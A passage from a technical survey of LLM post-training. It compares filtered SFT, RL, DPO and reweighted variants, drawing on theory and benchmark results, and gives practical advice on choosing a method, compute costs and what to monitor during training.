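The constant depends only on the reference policy, so training can't change it. The rest of the bound is $p$ times the average log-probability of the samples that passed, which is exactly what filtered SFT maximizes. Qin and Springenberg credit the bound to earlier work on RL, much of it in robotics.

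At the start of training, $\rho$ is 1 for every response, so the bound equals the true success rate. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the reference. If training continues until the policy fits the passing samples perfectly, the true success rate is 1 and each passing response is $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the bound is $p\,(1+\log(1/p))$.

| Reference success rate $p$ | Success rate after a perfect fit | Lower bound |
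|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.06 |

Since the bound starts at $p$, training that raises it can't leave the success rate below $p$. On hard prompts the bound guarantees little more than that, even though the fitted policy in the table is perfect. A loose bound therefore shows little about how good the policy is, and it isn't evidence that filtered SFT has produced a bad one.

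Qin and Springenberg leave the constant out of their final formula, but without it the inequality is trivial, because a success rate is never negative and the log-probability of a response is never positive.

### The reference policy, given that it passes

If the policy can be any distribution and samples are plentiful, the average log-probability of the passing samples is highest when the policy has the same distribution as those samples:

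$$\pi^+(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,R(y)}{p}$$

This is the reference policy conditioned on passing. RL with a KL penalty approaches the same policy as β approaches zero. Its optimum multiplies the reference probability of every passing response by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the failing ones alone and rescales, so its success rate is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $p=0.1$, passing responses make up 23% of the distribution at β = 1, 94% at β = 0.2 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Their proportions relative to each other don't change, so the distribution approaches $\pi^+$ as β goes to 0.

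Removing the penalty altogether is different from making it very small. With no penalty, every policy that never fails is optimal. Suppose the reference policy gives three passing responses 6%, 3% and 1% of the time. Filtered SFT leads to proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%, while RL without a penalty could just as well end up giving the first response every time. The policies that never fail differ in how far they are from the reference:

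$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log\frac1p+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^+)$$

So $\pi^+$ is the closest of them, at a distance of 2.3 in the example. The policy that always gives the first response is at 2.8.

Filtered SFT and RL share an optimum only if the checker is consistent. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. If the reference policy pulls each lever equally often, the reliable one produces twice as many successes, so filtered SFT learns to pull it two thirds of the time. This raises the success rate from 3/4 to 5/6, whereas RL with a vanishing penalty would pull the reliable lever every time. After filtering, a lucky success looks the same as a dependable one, which is also why filtered SFT improved so slowly in Russo's example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%. Human raters who disagree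 and software tests that fail at random would cause the same problem for language models.

### Success rate or its logarithm

Now suppose the developer draws new samples before every update. The gradient of the current policy's success rate is the REINFORCE gradient:

$$\nabla S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

For filtered SFT, suppose the developer samples responses to each prompt until one passes and takes a step on that response. It comes from the current policy conditioned on passing, so the average step is

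$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,\text{pass}\big]=\frac{\nabla S(\pi)}{S(\pi)}=\nabla\log S(\pi)$$

RL therefore follows the gradient of the success rate, while this form of filtered SFT follows the gradient of its logarithm, a distinction drawn by Davis and Recht. The table shows the size of each gradient with respect to the log-odds of success for an easy prompt with a success rate of 0.9 and a hard one with a success rate of 0.01. It assumes that training can change the log-odds on each prompt separately.

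| Method | Easy prompt (0.9) | Hard prompt (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Filtered SFT, one success per prompt | 0.10 | 0.99 |

RL updates the model about nine times as strongly on the easy prompt as on the hard one, while filtered SFT updates it about ten times as strongly on the hard prompt. Giving the hard prompt this extra weight requires much more sampling, since it takes 100 attempts on average to produce one success, compared with 1.1 for the easy prompt.

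How many successes the developer keeps matters a great deal here. With 100 attempts at each prompt and every success kept, the dataset contains on average 90 responses to the easy prompt and 1 to the hard one. The average step is then proportional to $\nabla S$, as in RL. Many pipelines fall in between. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, generate ten solutions to each problem and keep one correct solution. If the developer keeps at most one success from $k$ attempts, the step on each prompt is $\nabla S$ multiplied by

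$$\frac{1-(1-S)^k}{S}$$

With ten attempts, this factor is 1.1 on the easy prompt and 9.6 on the hard one, compared with 1.1 and 100 with unlimited attempts. The number of attempts therefore changes the method's objective, and a developer who describes the method only as "rejection sampling" has left that number out.

Giving hard prompts more weight also gives more weight to the checker's mistakes. Suppose 1% of the responses to a hard problem are sound and another 1% reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Half of the responses that pass the checker are then bad examples. Keeping one passing response per prompt gives this problem as much weight as any other, whereas RL would give it very little weight while the success rate is this low.

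If no attempt at a prompt passes, neither method can learn from that prompt. Jiang and colleagues describe several hybrid methods that address this by bringing in outside demonstrations. One of them, ReLIFT, alternates RL with SFT on the hardest questions.

### Stale samples and a limited policy

Most developers who use filtered SFT sample once and then train for many steps, so the gradient relation holds only for the first. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tries to correct for this without drawing new samples. It introduces a second distribution $q$ into the bound:

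$$S(\pi)\ge\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]$$

The bound is exact when $q=\pi$. In practice, $q$ is a slightly older copy of the policy, and the method is ordinary SFT with each passing response weighted by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This weighting gives more influence to responses that have become more likely during training. The ratio can become very large for long responses, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth it.

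In the example with two levers, exact fitting makes the odds in favour of the reliable lever 2 to 1. Updating $q$ and fitting again doubles the odds each time, to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1, and the policy approaches the optimum. Repeated rounds of filtered SFT would give the same sequence but would need new samples each time. The weights can also reinforce a choice for no good reason. Qin and Springenberg point out that the policy collapses onto a single action, which happens to be the right one in this example.

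With a consistent checker and an unrestricted policy, plain filtered SFT already leads to a perfect policy, which leaves nothing for iw-SFT to correct. Iw-SFT can therefore help only when training stops early or the policy class is too small.

If the policy class doesn't contain $\pi^+$, filtered SFT and RL produce different policies even with unlimited data. Filtered SFT minimizes the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\,\pi)$, which grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that passed the filter approaches zero. RL with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses, so giving some good responses very low probability increases it much less.

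The earlier one-parameter policy, in which raising θ makes response A more likely and B less likely, shows the difference. Suppose A and B pass, C fails, and the reference policy has θ = 0. Half of the passing samples are A and half are B, so filtered SFT stays at θ = 0, as DPO did, and succeeds 67% of the time. RL with a small enough penalty can again raise θ until B is rare. At θ = 3, the policy succeeds 95% of the time, but nearly always with A. With iw-SFT, θ = 0 is unstable. If A has a small lead by chance, each new fit initially enlarges the lead by about half, so the policy ends up where RL would.

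Repeating the training with new samples each round addresses stale data more directly. Costello and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on 2,000 of its own correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then used the resulting model to generate the next 2,000, and so on. Accuracy on new problems rose from 41.9% to 52.5% after the first round, then to 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% after the next three, though the last two gains are too small to mean much on a test of 500 problems. If the first round had brought the policy to $\pi^+$ on the training problems, a second round of the same kind would not have improved it on them. One pass through 2,000 examples at a low learning rate probably moved the policy only part of the way.

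### What failures add

Under the conditions of the gradient result, discarding failures does not change the average training step, even though most responses to a hard problem are failures. Failures also add nothing to the update in REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. A baseline gives them negative weight, but on fresh samples this reduces noise without changing the average step.

The earlier result that linear SPIN equals SFT rests on the same cancellation. Swamy and colleagues describe the term from the model's own samples as a REINFORCE gradient in which every sample gets a reward of 1, so its expected value is zero. Unlike their theorems about RLHF and DPO, this result requires no assumption about the policy class. It also suggests that a model's own samples are useful only when something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

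The cancellation fails when the samples are stale. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyze REINFORCE on a fixed set of samples from a policy μ, with a reward of 1 for a pass, −1 for a failure and a baseline $c$. It minimizes

$$R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\,\pi)-R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\,\pi)-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

plus a constant. Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the distributions of the passing and failing samples, and $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the shares of samples that pass and fail. The term with $\mu^+$ is filtered SFT. The term with $\mu^-$ pushes the policy away from the failures, and it has no lower limit, because the divergence keeps growing as the probability of a failed response approaches zero. On fresh samples this can't do much damage, since a response that has become rare hardly ever appears. On stored samples, training keeps pushing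 it down and eventually damages the whole model.

A negative baseline counteracts this by pulling the policy back towards μ. At $c=-1$, failures have zero weight, so the method is filtered SFT. Le Roux and colleagues look for a less drastic remedy by changing how responses are weighted. In the table, ρ is a response's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled.

| Method | Weight on passing samples | Weight on failing samples |
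|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT | 1 | 0 |
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | ρ | ρ |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(ρ, 1) | min(ρ, 1) |
| TOPR | 1 | min(ρ, 1) |

TOPR trains on successful responses as SFT does, giving them full weight even when they have become unlikely. It gives a failed response less weight as that response becomes less likely, so one whose probability has fallen from 10% to 1% has a weight of only 0.1.

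An experiment tested this with Llama 3 8B, which wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. Each method trained the model for one pass through these solutions, with no KL penalty. With naive REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its solutions contained no recognizable answer. PPO made little progress because it stops learning from a sample once ρ moves outside a narrow range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best.

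The most relevant comparison for the equivalence is between TOPR on all of the model's own samples and TOPR on only the successful ones, which is filtered SFT. Training on only the successes was stable but left accuracy substantially lower on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Including the failures helped most on problems that the model had rarely or never solved.

Performance was best when successes made up about 10–20% of the effective weight in the data. Developers can change this share by adjusting the baseline. If half of the samples pass, a baseline of 0.8 gives each success a weight of 0.2 and each failure a weight of 1.8, so successes make up 10% of the weight. This use of the baseline is very different from reducing noise, and the best value was often not the average reward.

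Le Roux and colleagues also changed the mixture by sampling 64 solutions to each problem, keeping the first correct one and filling the rest of the dataset with failures. Over repeated rounds, this reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform selection. Part of the gain may not come from the failures, since keeping one success per problem also shifts weight towards hard problems, as maximizing the log success rate does. On MATH, the technique helped less in early rounds, when successes were scarce.

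Full importance sampling performed as well as TOPR in the default set-up, but its gradients grew steadily, and a limit on their size hid the problem. When Le Roux and colleagues relaxed that limit and raised the share of failures to 60%, importance sampling increased the model's share of bad solutions from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

Costello and colleagues argue that failures might be redundant. They assume that where a right and a wrong solution diverge, the gradient for the wrong token is equal and opposite to the gradient for the right one, so training on the right token alone gives an update in the same direction at half the size. With only two possible tokens, the directions are opposite, but the sizes match only when each token has a probability of 50%. If the right token already has a probability of 90%, the gradient for the wrong one is nine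 times as large. With more than two tokens, the directions may not be opposite either. The TOPR experiments are also evidence against the argument.

### When another author wrote the responses

Some papers make a broader claim, that all SFT is a form of RL, including SFT on responses written by people or by another model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the gradient for a single demonstration $y^*$ and rewrite it as an average over the policy's own samples:

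$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The SFT gradient is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for copying the demonstration exactly, weighted by the inverse of the probability the policy assigns to that demonstration. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate case of RL with very sparse rewards and high variance.

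The identity is correct, but no one could run the RL method it describes. If a demonstration has 300 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 50%, it would reproduce the text about once in $10^{90}$ attempts. SFT avoids the high variance of this method because it reads the demonstration from the dataset instead of sampling it, and the tiny chance of sampling the text cancels the huge weight. The equivalence doesn't establish whether the demonstration is the only good response, or even a good one.

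Wu and colleagues nevertheless derive a useful modification, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies the SFT loss on each token by that token's current probability and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, DFT uses the gradient of the probability instead of the gradient of the log-probability. SFT and DFT therefore differ on each token in the same way that maximizing the log success rate differs from maximizing the success rate. DFT reduces the size of the gradient on a token's logit from 0.10 to 0.09 when the token's probability is 90%, and from 0.99 to 0.0099 when it is 1%.

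DFT thus largely ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This helps when those tokens are mistakes or quirks of the author's style, but hurts when they are facts the model hasn't learned. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that DFT works well for mathematics but is unstable on medical questions. They attribute the instability to a feedback loop in which responses that are already likely gain weight and become more likely, so the policy drifts away from the original model. Their method, ASFT, adds a KL penalty to the DFT loss to limit this drift.

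The table gives average accuracy in percent. Wu and colleagues used five benchmarks in their mathematics experiment, and Zhu and colleagues used three in their medical experiments.

| Task, model and number of examples | Before training | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 100,000 | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 | – |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
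| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

In mathematics, SFT lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. In medicine, the model trained with DFT on 10,000 examples scored below the untrained model. Adding a KL penalty to plain SFT did not help, averaging 31.0%, so ASFT's gain depends on combining the penalty with the new weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained on 30,000 mathematics examples, DFT and ASFT performed about equally well, which fits the idea that the penalty matters most when the data contain unfamiliar facts.

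In their main language-model test of iw-SFT, Qin and Springenberg also used responses from another source, training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by a Gemini model. The iw-SFT model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. The gains on two larger benchmarks were 0.4 and 3.5 points. Calculating the weights in the bound requires the probability that Gemini gave each response. Qin and Springenberg could not obtain this, so they used the starting model's probability instead. The trained model may well be better, but with this substitution the theorem no longer explains why. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used iw-SFT as a baseline and reports better final performance for its own method.

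These experiments show that reweighting can improve SFT on demonstrations. They don't test whether filtered SFT and RL are equivalent, because the policy being trained didn't generate the passing responses. Wu and colleagues come closer to testing this in a separate mathematics experiment with rewards. They report that DFT outperformed DPO and RAFT (an established form of filtered SFT) and matched or exceeded PPO and GRPO. This suggests that how successes are weighted explains some of the difference usually attributed to RL.

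### Generalization and forgetting

Many researchers believe that RL generalizes better than SFT and does less damage to a model's other abilities. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) makes the claim about generalization and compares the two methods on tasks with text and images. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper also found SFT indispensable as a first stage, because it stabilizes the format of the model's output before RL begins.

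*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) argues that RL forgets less than SFT because it tends to solve a new task with a policy close to the original model in KL divergence. If so, filtered SFT on the model's own samples should also forget less, for the same reason. Its ideal optimum, $\pi^+$, is the closest policy to the original model that never fails, with a divergence of only 2.3 in the earlier example with a 10% success rate. SFT on someone else's demonstration has no such limit. If a policy learned to give only the 300-token text from the earlier example, the divergence would be about 208. Evidence that SFT on outside demonstrations causes more forgetting than RL is therefore compatible with the equivalence between RL and filtered SFT.

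Costello and colleagues measured how much it matters who wrote the training solutions. They trained Gemma-2-2B on 2,000 GSM8K solutions from three sources and tested it on new problems. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 20 attempts.

| Author of the solutions | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.9% | 76.0% |
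| Gemma-2-2B itself | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, a larger model | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| People | 45.5% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning the model on its own solutions raised its single-attempt accuracy by nearly three times as much as fine-tuning it on human solutions. The larger model's solutions worked about as well as its own, so authorship doesn't fully explain the difference. The two models are closely related, so their solutions are probably similar in style. Scoring also required an exact answer format, which may have put the model trained on human solutions at a disadvantage.

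After training on the larger set of 6,000 human solutions, the model's single-attempt accuracy was only 44.0%, but it solved 85.6% of problems within 20 attempts, compared with 81.0% after training on 6,000 of its own solutions. Human solutions may have taught it new approaches that it couldn't yet use reliably. Filtered SFT mainly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do, as expected if the model is approaching $\pi^+$. These experiments didn't include an RL run or measure performance on unrelated tasks.

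*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tracked how generalization changed during training. It used a card game from Chu and colleagues' work, in which a model must combine four cards arithmetically to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the generalization test. The models were trained with SFT, then with RL using PPO. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules.

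| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Accuracy under the original rules kept rising throughout SFT, while accuracy under the changed rules peaked early and then fell. RL recovered almost all of the loss for Qwen and about three quarters of it for Llama, but somewhat reduced accuracy under the original rules. If SFT had gone on too long, RL could no longer recover the lost accuracy. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores abilities that SFT has eroded and doesn't create new ones.

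Neither model did better after RL than at its best point during SFT, so stopping SFT early would have worked at least as well on this measure. The comparison slightly favors SFT, because Jin and colleagues chose the early checkpoint for its score under the changed rules. RL also always started from the end of SFT, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of its starting point. Testing the equivalence would require starting both methods from the same model and using that model's own correct answers for filtered SFT.

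They also looked for the cause in the weights. A weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of directions (singular vectors), each with a number (its singular value) that measures how strongly the matrix acts along that pair. The singular values hardly changed during SFT or RL, but the directions rotated. Restoring the directions that belong to the largest 20% of singular values recovered 70–80% of performance under the changed rules. The pattern of rotation was nearly identical for SFT and RL, even though the two methods had opposite effects on generalization.

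## Choosing a method for a given model, dataset and budget

Before training, a developer can find out who wrote the responses in a dataset and how often the model already succeeds at the task, but not whether the network can represent the optimal policy. Facts about the dataset and the model's current success rate indicate which premises of the equivalence results are likely to fail, and they usually narrow the choice to one or two methods. There is little evidence for some of the resulting advice.

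### Questions to ask before training

The choice of method depends first on who wrote the responses in the dataset. Zhao and colleagues sort training methods this way because outside responses can teach a model behaviour it would rarely produce itself, while its own samples let training correct what it actually does. Offline DPO is a sensible first choice if the starting model wrote the preference pairs. If other models wrote them, the evidence favours fitting an explicit reward model and using it to label the policy's own responses. That evidence is moderately strong because it comes from matched runs, but they used small models and mainly covered summarisation.

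Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took the chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, so neither came from the model being trained. DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, while SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Pairs from other models can evidently help when the contrast is large. The experiment did not include the model's own samples, so we don't know whether they would have helped more.

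If a program can check answers, either against known solutions or by running software tests, online training is the clear choice. Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs support this, and suggest that the choice of online method matters less. Without such a program, online training depends on how well a reward model ranks the policy's own responses. If the reward model ranks them badly, theory and small experiments support using DPO on the original labels instead.

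Sampling also requires a policy that sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, eight attempts at a prompt will all fail 92% of the time, so the developer needs either more attempts or demonstrations from people or a stronger model. This advice follows from how the methods work, so it needs little experimental support.

In theory, the choice also depends on how much of the network training can change, because a restricted policy class favours RLHF if the reward model is good. The practical evidence for this is weak. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA, a common method that freezes the network and trains small added matrices. On grade-school mathematics, the two differed by 0.3 points for SFT and 1.6 for DPO, less than the variation between DPO runs. Li did not run RL at this size, so the experiment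 can't show whether LoRA favours RL.

When there are few comparisons to train on, the evidence favours an explicit reward model, but it comes only from one theorem with unusual assumptions and from experiments with GPT-2-large. Adding more pairs doesn't always help. In Ettinger and colleagues' DPO runs, scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The choice of pairs also matters when the labelling budget is limited. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how far DPO's policy falls short of the optimum, and both depend on how informative the selected pairs are. Selecting pairs with these bounds in mind required fewer labels than common selection rules did.

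### What sampling costs

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) places DPO close to SFT in complexity because DPO requires no sampling during training. Four papers from autumn 2026 give a rough idea of the resources training actually requires. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) covers a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) covers LoRA training on one H100 GPU. *AnesTRACE* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model for anaesthesia, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a much larger project.

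| Source | SFT, GPU-hours | DPO, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Mid-Training* | 6 | – | 68–76 |
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 11 | 33 | – |
| *AnesTRACE* | 34 | 4 | – |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 17,205 | – | 763 |

These projects used different hardware and amounts of data, so the table mainly shows how much the ratios vary. RL cost more than ten times as much as SFT in the first project and less than a twentieth as much in the last, where the released RL run had only 40 steps.

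Response length strongly affects how much compute RL needs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the compute and energy used to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. After a shared SFT stage, post-training took 7,128 GPU-hours for the Instruct model, which answers directly, and 96,561 for the Think model, which first writes out its reasoning. Both models went through RL, but the Think model's responses averaged over 10,000 tokens and its RL stage had more steps. Generating those responses used 87% of the Think model's post-training energy, while the GPUs that update the weights were idle about three quarters of the time.

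The final run also uses only a small part of the compute budget. Experiments before the final runs accounted for 97.1% of Olmo 3's DPO compute, so the total was about 34 times the compute of the final runs. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. A method that needs little compute per run lets a small team try many settings.

### Direct comparisons

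Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave conflicting results. *Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in the original DPO paper's summarization test, GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%. Two 2024 papers, Xu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and Ivison and colleagues' *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, favoured PPO. Li objects that such studies covered only two or three algorithms and often mixed up differences between algorithms with differences between implementations.

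Li therefore trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes with eight algorithms in one codebase, using grade-school math problems from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, and the preference methods used pairs that the model generated. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. It includes SimPO, which drops the reference policy and corrects for length, and SGRPO, a version of GRPO.

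| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, far more than the variation between runs, but took about six times as long as SFT. On the harder MATH problems, though, the same two models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li did not test online RL on the larger models.

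The reversal at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO goes from worst to best, is due in large part to formatting. These scores count only answers in a required format. Under a looser rule that extracts an answer from any format, SimPO's score falls to about 80.9% and SFT's rises to about 80.3%. The looser rule probably picks out the wrong number in some of SimPO's answers, so part of its lead under the strict rule may be real. A software bug also made repeated runs at this size identical, so each score effectively comes from one run.

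Li also compared 20 variants of DPO, with five runs each, and found none significantly better than the original. SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO. That seems a reasonable default, but the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. The best variant was 4.1 points ahead of the original, and even that difference was not significant under Li's strict correction for multiple comparisons.

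A bigger problem is that Li used the same learning rate for every method in the main comparison. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO is very sensitive to its settings, so Li's ranking may partly reflect which methods happen to suit that learning rate.

Online RL doesn't always outperform DPO. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 21% for a planner trained with DPO and 18% for one trained with GRPO. The difference is only nine instructions, so it is weak evidence for DPO, but it doesn't support the usual ranking of online RL above DPO either.

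### What open recipes do

Developers of the best-documented open models use these methods in sequence instead of choosing one. The Tülu 3 recipe runs SFT first, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same order and reports that the RL stage brought notable improvements. OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Tülu 3 had used with Llama 3.1, so developers who copy the stages of a recipe still need to adjust the settings for their own model.

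Olmo 3 also follows this order. Its Instruct recipe used about 2.2 million prompts for SFT, then 260,000 for DPO and 172,000 for RL. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
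| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO brought most of the improvement in chat. RL then reversed some of that gain but greatly improved math performance. The stages used different data and rewards, so the table shows what each stage added to this recipe but can't show which algorithm is better.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the DPO stage is necessary, using the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Its average on ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and RL, and 74.1 after all three. Each figure comes from one run, so the 0.8-point gap between the two-stage recipes is little evidence that either is better. The full recipe may have done best because the DPO model solved more competition problems when it had up to 32 attempts, which gave RL more successes to reinforce.

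Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO for tight budgets and tasks with clear preferences, and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. The Olmo 3 results fit the advice on DPO better than the advice on RLHF, since DPO alone produced large gains in mathematics. They also show that judging a training stage by its immediate score can mislead. When the team limited response length during DPO, the Instruct model scored lower on some benchmarks after that stage but ended up better after RL.

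Some recent recipes omit DPO. The compute records for the Indic reasoning model list SFT and RL but no preference stage, and Jiang and colleagues find that application studies increasingly combine SFT with RL. Post-training can still be a small share of all training compute. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that post-training took 0.3% to 0.5% of the compute for OLMo 2, and that SFT took about 3% of the post-training compute.

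### Measurements during training

Training logs usually show the loss and the share of dataset pairs that the model ranks correctly, but neither reveals much about what the policy now writes. Four other measurements are more useful, although none has an established threshold.

The developer should first check how accurately the implicit reward and the explicit reward model rank the policy's own responses. At each saved checkpoint, the developer samples two responses to each of several hundred prompts, asks people or a trusted judge model to pick the better one, and counts how often each reward's ranking matches their choice. With 400 pairs, the standard error of each match rate is about 2.5 percentage points. If the explicit model's accuracy falls during training, the policy has probably moved beyond the responses the labels cover, and the developer should stop training or collect new labels.

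The log-probability of chosen responses shows whether they are becoming more or less likely as the gap between chosen and rejected rewards grows. In *AnesTRACE*'s DPO run, the implicit reward of chosen responses rose over 100 steps, that of rejected ones fell, and the gap reached about 1.2. A run with rewards of −2.0 for chosen responses and −3.2 for rejected ones would have the same gap and the same loss, but with β at 0.1, its chosen responses would be about 500 million times less likely than before training. A fall that large is a reason to read samples from the policy.

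The developer should measure the KL divergence on fresh samples, because the dataset can't show a shift towards responses it lacks. If the divergence is high, a larger β, fewer steps or an added KL penalty can reduce it. A high divergence isn't always harmful. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from RL and saw no over-optimization as a result, but their rewards came largely from programs that check answers.

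For tasks with a checker, the developer should track the success rate separately for each level of difficulty, because an improvement on easy prompts can hide a group that never improves. To form the groups, the developer can sample eight responses per prompt before training and sort the prompts by the number of successes. Before RL on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time, because it had little left to learn from them. If a group's success rate stays at zero, the developer needs to add demonstrations or easier prompts.

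### Twenty thousand pairs from another model

Suppose a small team has an 8-billion-parameter SFT model for general chat, 20,000 preference pairs written by another model, and no way to check answers automatically. The fact that another model wrote the pairs is a reason to try online training, but without a checker the team must first find out whether it can get a trustworthy reward.

The team should first set aside 500 prompts for a final test. Its model then writes two responses to each of 400 other prompts, and team members mark the better response in each pair. This takes 20 hours at three minutes per pair. The team should not train on these labels, because they are its only direct evidence about its own model's responses.

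The borrowed pairs need checking too. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the chosen response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs, and a policy can learn from these labels to write longer responses. Ettinger and colleagues kept the difference within 100 tokens for chat. If most of the remaining pairs contain two similar responses, the team should look for pairs with more contrast before training.

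Rafailov and colleagues would then run SFT on the chosen responses, but the Olmo 3 result suggests that this could make the team's model worse if it already writes better answers than the chosen ones. A blind comparison of the model's answers with the chosen ones on 100 prompts should reveal any large difference in quality.

The team should run offline DPO next, as a baseline. *AnesTRACE*'s run on about 4,000 pairs took 4 GPU-hours, so 20,000 pairs might take 20. Mahadik and colleagues' core grid has three learning rates and three values of β. Running all nine settings for 30% of the training and finishing the best two would take about 82 GPU-hours. The team should choose among them by comparing chat responses, because static benchmarks can favour different settings. For the 4-billion-parameter model in that study, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was five times the best one for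 chat. Tuning on a tiny stand-in model would save compute but make the rankings less reliable, as two judge models ranked the settings almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more but disagreed at 0.6 billion.

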